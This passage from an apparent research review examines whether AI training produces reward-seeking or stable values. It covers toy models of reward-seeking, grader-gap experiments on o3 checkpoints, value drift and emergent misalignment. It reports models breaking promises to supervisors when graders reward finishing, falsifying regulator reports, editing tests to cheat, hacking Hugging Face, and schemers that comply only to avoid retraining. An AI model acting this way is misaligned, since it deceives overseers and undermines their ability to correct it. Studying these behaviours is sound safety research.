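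Here, further training moved the agent from something like the unintended goal towards the intended one. Elliott and colleagues also found that the network kept changing after its behaviour had become nearly perfect and almost constant, and that it became simpler by several measures. A network can therefore change internally while its score stays constant. They don't suggest that the agent's goal changed during this period.

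Brown and Young went further and tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that represent how much the agent values each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. In a simplified form, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features:

$$v=\phi\cdot w$$

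Here φ lists the object's features and w their values. Training on an object raises v until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ, at which the model treats the agent as pursuing the object well enough. Each of the object's features gets an equal part of the increase:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^{2}}\,\phi$$

The full version adds a matrix that lets the agent learn about some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The table uses the simplified rule with 1/τ = 1.4 and all values starting at zero.

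| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red ring | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

This one rule reproduces the patterns described earlier in the real agents. An agent trained on red crosses and then red rings already values red when the second stage begins, so it learns to value rings only half as much as an agent trained on red rings alone. Training on red rings first reverses the result.

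The agent still values crosses afterwards because the second stage contains none, so liking them costs it nothing. Some of Brown and Young's mazes did include a second object that earned no reward. In the simplified model, the values then change in the direction

$$(1-P_{\text{goal}})\,\phi_{\text{goal}}-P_{\text{other}}\,\phi_{\text{other}}$$

where each P is the probability that the agent goes to that object. With a red ring as the goal and a red cross as the other object, training pushes the value of crosses down. The pushes on red mostly cancel, because red doesn't help to tell the two objects apart. The unrewarded cross does the same job as the moved coin in CoinRun.

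Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to the choices of 298 agents. The model's score is the average gap between its predictions and the agents' choices, so a perfect score is zero. It scored 0.15, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.20 for a version that used only the last stage of training. No model that adds up separate values for each feature could have scored better than about 0.12. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had real effects but explained little of the overall variation. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it scored 0.19 on agents with two stages, which is still much better than chance.

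Training history and the network's biases therefore largely determined these agents' goals. But Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random start, so they didn't measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. They note that the many similar histories in their data partly make up for this. Training twenty copies on one history from different random starts would measure the difference directly, and repeating the experiment with agents selected for fast learning would show whether such selection makes their goals less predictable.

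## Why varied training may favour seeking reward itself

Varied training can rule out goals that work in only some tasks. For example, an agent that always runs to the end of the level stops scoring well once the coin moves. But an agent that seeks whatever the current task rewards still scores well wherever it can work out how its grader, the process that scores it, will judge the result. Some researchers therefore expect varied training to produce reward-seeking, in which a system chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards.

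### Which motives training strengthens

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sets out the general rule behind this expectation. A pattern of thought gains influence over an AI to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. If a cleaning robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever in its network made it pick up the trash. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to arise, which plays a role similar to that of a prior in Bayesian updating.

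Very different motives can do equally well under this rule. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants a close cause of selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that being selected would let it bring about later, like the earlier agent that did its tasks so it could later collect blue cups. A patchwork of narrow motives could do just as well, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing a reward model.

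Reward-seekers are only one type of fitness-seeker. If a developer tests a model by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker accepts. A fitness-seeker that wants lasting influence over the model's behaviour declines, because it expects the developer to train away whatever motivation led the model to accept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise at all. One reason is inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that exploiting a flawed grader is allowed, so an obedient model can score nearly as well as one that cares about its score.

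Variety matters most to whether training favours fitness-seeking or the patchwork. In an unfamiliar environment, a patchwork may contain no motive that fits. But if the model knows what would score well there, training strengthens the general motive that uses this knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris point out, however, that developers might use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a few motives would be enough. For example, ten thousand programming tasks with different content might all reward passing the tests.

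Mallen and Shlegeris say their causal picture is simplified and omits important mechanisms. One of these is reflection, in which an AI thinks over its own motives and perhaps revises them. A capable system might change its values this way without any change in what training rewards.

### Two habits competing for reward

The toy model in *Physics of RL* expresses this rule in equations. If the system reasons about reward on a fraction p of its attempts and simply does the task on the rest, its expected reward is

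$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where s_R is its average reward when it reasons about reward, and s_L is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls these the reward-seeking skill and the local skill.

All three quantities change during training. The system reasons about reward more often if doing so earns more than not doing so, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it. Gradient ascent on R behaves this way. Let z, x and y be the log-odds of p, s_R and s_L, so that each quantity stays between 0 and 1. Then

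$$\frac{dz}{dt}=K_z\,p(1-p)(s_R-s_L)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha_R K_R\,p\,s_R(1-s_R),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\alpha_L K_L\,(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)$$

The α's are the learnabilities of the two skills. The K's account for transfer between environments. If the system trains on N similar environments at once, and a fraction c of any change in one carries over to each of the others, then

$$K = 1 + c\,(N-1)$$

The habit of reasoning about reward, skill at that reasoning, and local skill can each have a different c, and so a different K. *Physics of RL* focuses on the case where reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers. For example, learning to guess what a grader will reward in one environment might help in the next, while knowing the layout of one maze does not help in another.

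In a single environment, reward-seeking is less likely to become dominant if the system rarely reasons about reward to begin with, because training has few chances to reinforce it.

Suppose a system reasons about reward on 1% of attempts, earning 0.5 on average when it does and 0.2 otherwise. Both learnabilities are 1. Half of any change in the habit or skill of reward-seeking carries over to each of the other environments, but local skills don't carry over. These are the results of solving the equations for three different numbers of environments.

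| Environments | K for reward-seeking | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Peaks at 1.01%, then falls |
| 20 | 10.5 | Peaks at about 1.2%, then falls |
| 100 | 50.5 | Passes 50% and approaches 100% |

With one environment, the local skill reaches 0.5 before p has moved noticeably, and from then on reasoning about reward is the worse habit. With 100 environments, each one reinforces reasoning about reward a little, and the effects add up. By the time the local skill reaches 0.48, the system is reasoning about reward on half of its attempts and earning about 0.9 when it does, and the local skill then gets less and less practice.

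### How many environments it takes

*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to win. With the settings above, it is about 60. It rises to about 600 if the system initially reasons about reward on only 0.1% of attempts, and to about 6,000 at 0.01%.

The pattern follows from the equations. While p is small, the local skill improves at a pace that depends on neither p nor N, so reward-seeking has a fixed time in which to become established. Its growth rate depends on the product Kp. In this example, reward-seeking prevails if Kp starts above roughly 0.3, so a system that is ten times less likely to reason about reward needs ten times the K, and therefore about ten times as many environments. Plotting the critical number of environments against the initial tendency on logarithmic axes therefore gives a straight line, which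 approximately matches the result in the post.

*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another. It places each one at a random point in an abstract space, makes transfer between them weaken with distance, and draws learnabilities and starting skills at random. With up to 10,000 environments and three layouts of the space, the critical number of environments again rose as the initial tendency fell. The post rescaled distances separately for each layout, so the slopes of these trends are informative but the absolute numbers of environments mostly aren't.

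### What the result depends on

The argument depends almost entirely on reward-seeking transferring between environments better than local skill does. If both transferred equally well, all three K's would be equal. Adding environments would then speed up all three equations by the same factor, and the outcome would be the same as with one environment. In the example, reward-seeking would lose however many environments there were. Many skills unrelated to graders also transfer widely, and a commenter on the post gives arithmetic as an example.

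A head start helps reward-seeking a great deal but isn't necessary. If both skills started at the same level in the example, the critical number would rise from about 60 to about 200. Kp would then have to start at about 1, where the reward-seeking skill, pooled across environments, improves as fast as the local skill does in each one.

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that neither skill helps the other. In a more plausible version, a reward-seeker could draw on local skill but not the reverse, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. But reasoning about the grader takes time, and the model doesn't penalise that time. Another commenter objects that if reward-seeking sits on top of local skill, the system would do better to improve the local skill and skip the extra reasoning. Even a small penalty for long answers would then count against reward-seeking in tasks the system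 already does almost perfectly.

The habit of reasoning about reward may not spread as the toy model assumes either. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning changes language models that have already learned several strategies from their initial training data. It distinguishes choosing among strategies from getting better at them, much as the toy model separates p from the two skills, and finds that improvement sometimes matters less than choice. But it also finds that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems. A model that did this with motives could think about its grader in programming tasks and nowhere else, so training on more kinds of task wouldn't necessarily make the habit general.

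In the example above, each new environment brought its own training, but a developer may have only a fixed amount of computation to divide among them. With 100 environments, each local skill would then get a hundredth of the practice. Reward-seeking would still learn at about half its single-environment rate, because half of what it gained in each environment would carry over to the others. The ratio is the same as before, so in the toy model more variety still favours reward-seeking, as long as it transfers better than local skills and the budget is large enough for it to develop.

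Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research for measuring training pressures, could help test claims like these on real training runs. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues verified it on several training pipelines and models.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Researchers need a way to detect reward-seeking before they can test whether varied training favours it. A model's score isn't enough, because a model that wants approval and a model that wants what its developer intends behave alike whenever the grader is right. Exploiting a flawed grader isn't a reliable sign either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a simple agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without any concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward while behaving exactly as its developer wanted. For example, it might notice that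 it could cheat on a test, but do the task honestly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch the cheating.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how much its behaviour changes. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated a grader's preference as an established fact. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models often recognize the test. One model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

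A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of code and starts to write in that style, it may have inferred that users prefer it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader G against another authority D, such as users or the company's leadership, and trained two copies of each model. In one copy, the documents said that G prefers feature f and D prefers the opposite. In the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as

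$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

The gap is +1 for a model that always obeys the grader and −1 for one that always obeys the other authority. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model might ignore both authorities, weigh them equally, or fail to recall the documents while it works.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs. One of the four was a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

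Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against every other authority. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. Of the four sets that the researchers examined in most detail, the rise was clear on short programming problems and a task about keeping promises, but mixed on the other two.

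### Honesty that depends on the grader

In the task about promises, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its work without it. Højmark and colleagues used documents to tell one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

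| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers mostly report these results in log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100% can't move much further. The contrast between the checkpoints is just as clear on that scale. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The gap also grew from small to large between the checkpoints in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

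The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, so almost all of the gap between the two copies came from the one that learned the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded finishing the task. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it.

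### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had instilled loyalty to users least firmly. Even so, the failure affects the comparison between users and the grader, which matters most in practice.

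The second check used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. These figures are for one choice of style on the short problems. Redwood's separate impression was that the first model had come to seek reward more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than that particular trick.

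These checks support the measurement but provide little evidence about the effect of variety. The o3 experiment compared earlier and later checkpoints from one run, and the later ones had more training. To test the toy model, a developer would have to train copies of a model for the same length of time on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment and compare their grader gaps. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on small models, in which researchers would first increase the models' tendency to reason about reward so that the effect appears at that scale.

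*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first published attempt to repeat the o3 result on an open model. It used Olmo 3, whose developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Siding with the grader did not increase as it had in o3.

The same kind of training did make Olmo mention more often that it might be under evaluation. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentioned possible evaluation about twice as often. A model can recognise a test without aiming for the grader's approval, so the two results are compatible.

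Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety, for reward-seeking to grow much. It may also have failed to connect the documents with its work. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. The toy model predicts almost no effect below the critical number of environments, but nobody knows that number for Olmo, so the model can explain the failure too easily. Still, the failure makes it harder to argue that any reinforcement learning will produce the o3 trend.

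Other signs of reward-seeking don't depend on invented documents. In tests designed to bring it out, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, concludes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The grader gaps alone can't support that conclusion, because they come from one run of one model family and a replication failed.

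### One stable value or many changing ones?

A reward-seeker that always wants approval may seem to change its values when only its beliefs about how to get approval have changed. For example, it may be honest under one grader and dishonest under the next, and change its programming style too. Training could instead make a model value the things its grader rewards for their own sake. Its values would then change whenever training rewarded different things, and stay the same until further training. These two models would behave differently from each other, and from a model that does what its developer intends.

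| Situation | Wants the grader's approval | Values what the grader used to reward | Wants what the developer intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader's preferences have changed | Changes at once | Carries on as before | Changes only if it thinks the developer's wishes have changed |
| The grader and the developer disagree | Sides with the grader | Sides with neither on principle | Sides with the developer |
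| The model is sure that no grader is present | Hard to predict | Carries on as before | Does what the developer would want |

The late o3 checkpoint fits the first description better than the second. If training had taught it to value finishing tasks for their own sake, both copies should have broken the promise often, whatever the documents said about the grader. Instead, one did so in 87% of attempts and the other in 9%. But training on the documents changed the copies' weights, so it may have made one copy value honesty more instead of changing its belief about the grader. Training the honest copy on the opposite documents would help distinguish these explanations. If its belief had changed, it should go back to breaking promises about as fast as it learns the new facts.

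A smaller example from the same study doesn't have this problem, because the weights stayed fixed. A late checkpoint was supposed to give a user a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model answered 4. This is one hand-picked transcript, but in it the model responded immediately to new evidence, as we would expect if it had a fixed desire for approval.

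If the grader gap measures values, then values changed during the o3 run. The gap in the promise task grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. The toy model describes this sort of change, in which training moves the system's values towards a fixed end point where one motive has displaced the others. Once p is close to 1, nothing in the model lowers it.

Training may have a less settled outcome when developers keep switching between objectives, as they often do with language models. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes generalists, which handle all the objectives in one way, from conditional policies, which behave differently in each environment, and from "strategy churn", in which the model's strategy keeps changing. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there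 is to share circuitry between them. A reward-seeker would be a generalist, and a patchwork of motives would be a conditional policy. Only churn would involve values that keep changing, and it is largely unnecessary if the model can identify its current grader.

A system with a fixed desire for reward can handle every task, as in the earlier mazes, whereas a system that has to acquire a new value for each task needs further training. An outer loop that selects for quick adaptation should therefore favour the first system, provided that system can infer what its grader will reward. This is an inference from the toy model and the maze examples, and no experiment has compared grader gaps in models with and without meta-training. If it is right, strong selection for learnability would tend to produce a stable value, but one that most developers would not choose.

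Such a value determines very little when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues say the system's behaviour is then no longer anchored to what its developers intend, because the approval it was tracking is undefined. It might imagine what a sensible grader would want and behave well, or look for some other score to raise. As an example of how this can go wrong, Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Training had presumably never rewarded such a break-in, but the models arrived at it by pursuing a high score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that some people found o3's late checkpoints less worrying because each seemed to be "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", with no plans beyond the current task. Such a system has no reason to protect its goal from later training, whereas one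 that seeks approval only to serve a longer-term aim does have a reason, and would stop seeking approval once graders could no longer affect that aim. Measuring the grader gap can't distinguish the two, because both follow the grader while it still matters to them.

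## How far later training moves a language model's values

A language model goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining it learns to predict large amounts of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. Developers usually add preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or graders prefer, or other kinds of reinforcement learning. A company that adopts the model may then train it further on company data, and some agents keep learning from their own work. If models that learn new tasks easily also changed their values easily, each of these rounds could cause drift.

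### Which stage sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models through training, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's value v on topic T is the average of these probabilities, and drift is the change in it between two points in training:

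$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

where s is one of the three stances.

Supervised fine-tuning changed stances substantially and early in training. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, so the shifts in stance were a side effect.

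Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one algorithm, SimPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. They suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets expressed views that were too similar, so they built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides. Training towards the supportive side raised supportive answers on immigration by 0.53 with the DPO algorithm, by 0.15 with SimPO, and not at all with PPO. The model was the same in all three cases, so the size of the shift depended on the training method as well as on the model's ability to learn.

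Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. Its researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models closely matched the released ones on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families, and reward-seeking did grow during reinforcement learning in the o3 run.

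However, a stance is only weak evidence of a value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that changing the prompt shifted most of the ten value dimensions it measured. A model that changes its opinion when told to may have a fixed aim of giving the kind of answer it predicts people want. Fine-tuning on WildChat could have changed that prediction.

### The pull back towards pretraining

If later training mostly adds a thin layer on top of pretraining, further training might remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare it to a spring. Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

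$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}_i})$$

Here 𝒟ᵢ is one of the datasets the model has learned from, |𝒟ᵢ| is its size, and Δ is how much further the model moves from that dataset when it trains on something new. F is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small disturbance moves the model about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another.

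Their first experiment tested whether a model is easier to move backwards through its training than forwards. They split the fine-tuning of three Llama models into thirds and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied a lot. The losses were 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards in one comparison, and 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

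In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. They also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The early fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

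Larger models usually learn new tasks more easily, so the comparison of sizes fits the idea that ease of learning makes alignment easier to lose. But the negative examples also pushed the models in the direction they moved, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining pulled them back. If pretraining does have this effect, a developer could predict the resulting change by examining the pretrained model, which would not be possible if later training changed values at random.

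### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI reports that training a model to answer incorrectly in any one of many narrow domains causes emergent misalignment, while training it to answer correctly does not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini for false information or vulnerable code also caused emergent misalignment, most strongly in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

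*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to features inside the network that represent misaligned characters. On this account, training on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like a kind of character it already represented, rather than giving it a new goal.

It is less clear how easily a model moves in and out of this state. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 examples of safe advice realigned the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But both results were mostly an effect of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could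 misalign the model again.

### Refusals, skills and values

A lower score on a safety test can mean at least three different things.

| What the model lost or changed | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Helps with harmful requests but answers ordinary questions as before |
| Skills | Gives confused or mistaken answers, including to ordinary questions |
| Values | Gives coherent but harmful answers to ordinary questions on many topics |

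Emergent misalignment is the closest of these results to a change in values. Rao and colleagues asked the models eight harmless questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model also rated it as coherent, which rules out loss of skill as the explanation. They saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, so loss of refusals doesn't explain the result either. Still, a model that has taken on a character could drop it when the prompt changes.

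Most evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data concerns refusals. For example, training on mathematics problems can break a model's safety guardrails. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) suggests that updates for the new task start at right angles to the directions in the network that affect safety, so they seem harmless. As training continues, the shape of the loss landscape bends its path towards those directions. Training on a skill could therefore damage safety without rewarding anything unsafe. Fine-tuned models also sometimes respond incoherently to safety prompts, so part of a drop in safety scores may reflect lost skill.

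### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some agents now generate their own training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers trained models on data the models had generated themselves and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell in every model, and fell further as training went on. The models drifted without an attacker or any reward for harm, but HarmBench mainly measures refusals.

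*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists four ways in which embodied agents can become less safe: changes in weights, accumulated memories, faulty tools and worsening workflows. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a concern with cost, in 105 work scenarios where these traits shouldn't have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. An agent that chooses worse settings because it remembers an impatient user may be applying a belief about that user too widely, rather than becoming impatient itself.

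*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) claims that alignment is fragile because agents can learn, which is the claim closest to the argument for drift. It reports that experience within an agent's context can easily override earlier alignment training. To show that learnability is the cause, researchers would have to compare agents that learn from the same experience at different speeds. *SEABench* (2026) might suit this test, since it compares an agent's safety before and after a series of ordinary updates to improve its work or respond to feedback.

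### A penalty for moving away from a reference model

Developers have a simple way to limit change during reinforcement learning. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new model moves away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π gives the new model's probabilities for its answers, π_ref gives the reference model's, and r is the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales them to add up to 1:

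$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model supports a policy in 10% of its answers, and training gives a reward of 1 for support and 0 for anything else. With β = 1, a model that always supported the policy would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −1.30. An unchanged model would get an average reward of 0.10 with no penalty. The total is highest when the model supports the policy 23% of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.23 and a penalty of 0.07. A weaker penalty allows more change.

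| β | Best share of supportive answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

This probably explains why PPO, which includes the penalty, hardly changed the stances of the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained. When they reduced β, stances moved further. DPO also has a β, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference, while *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a smaller β generally favours learning the new preferences over keeping old abilities.

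The penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad. It applies only to the prompts used in training, so behaviour on other prompts can still change. A company that later fine-tunes the model on its own data may not use a penalty.

### How training can amplify a starting preference

A reward often leaves part of a model's behaviour open. Geodesic's toy model shows what training might do with that part. The model chooses among several actions, and action i has probability

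$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Training adjusts each θ in proportion to how often the action occurs and how much better than average it is:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a coding model can succeed at a task because it wants to help the user (A) or because it wants a high score (B). Both earn 1, and failure earns 0. The gap between A and B then changes at the rate

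$$\frac{d(\theta_A - \theta_B)}{dt} = (1-\bar r)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

If A starts more common than B, this rate is positive, so A's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. The table shows the results of these equations for a model that initially fails 90% of the time, succeeds through A 6% of the time and succeeds through B 4% of the time.

| Overall success rate | Share of successes due to A |
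|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

If B had started with 6% and A with 4%, B would have taken over, and the success rate would have risen in the same way. As with the earlier maze agents, a developer couldn't tell from the score which goal had taken over.

Real training estimates these updates from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated runs in which two equally rewarded actions started out equally common. Separate runs ended up with different mixtures of the two, and the differences were larger with small batches and a high learning rate. In the report's terms, the objective was unanchored at the start, and training then made it harder to change.

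A KL penalty would counteract this. Because A and B earn the same reward, the best solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at 60 to 40. The penalty therefore preserves whatever the reward doesn't determine, as long as it shows up in the model's output.

A good start offers less protection when the reward favours the bad behaviour. Geodesic also considered a model that can earn 0.8 on average by working honestly, or 1 by cheating. If cheating is rare at first, the model initially learns to work honestly. But once its average reward passes 0.8, honest work earns less than average, and enough further training leads to cheating. Geodesic presents these toy models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models, and they cover only one task at a time.

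### Good traits that resisted harmful training

Training can also make good behaviour harder to remove. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health and law. These conversations made up 5% of the training data in a reinforcement-learning run. A baseline model had the same amount of training without them.

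The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness brought no significant improvement on a sample of ten tests, so the improvements depended on the reward, not just the topics.

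Jagadeesh and colleagues then used prompts to push both models towards giving bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait training had weakened only the effect of the harmful prompts.

They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell.

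| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Judged by its HealthBench score, the trait-trained model learned the bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model did, but its behaviour outside medicine changed far less. This is the best evidence in language models that a system can learn a new task without a matching change in its broader values, somewhat as animals have kept their core processes while other traits evolved. A serious weakness of the comparison is that the other model had no reinforcement learning, so a long run of any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance. Jagadeesh and colleagues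 acknowledge this and call the result preliminary.

A trait's persistence through later training is useful only if the trait is good. If reinforcement learning can entrench honesty, it can presumably also entrench a desire for reward.

### Do adaptable models lose their values more easily?

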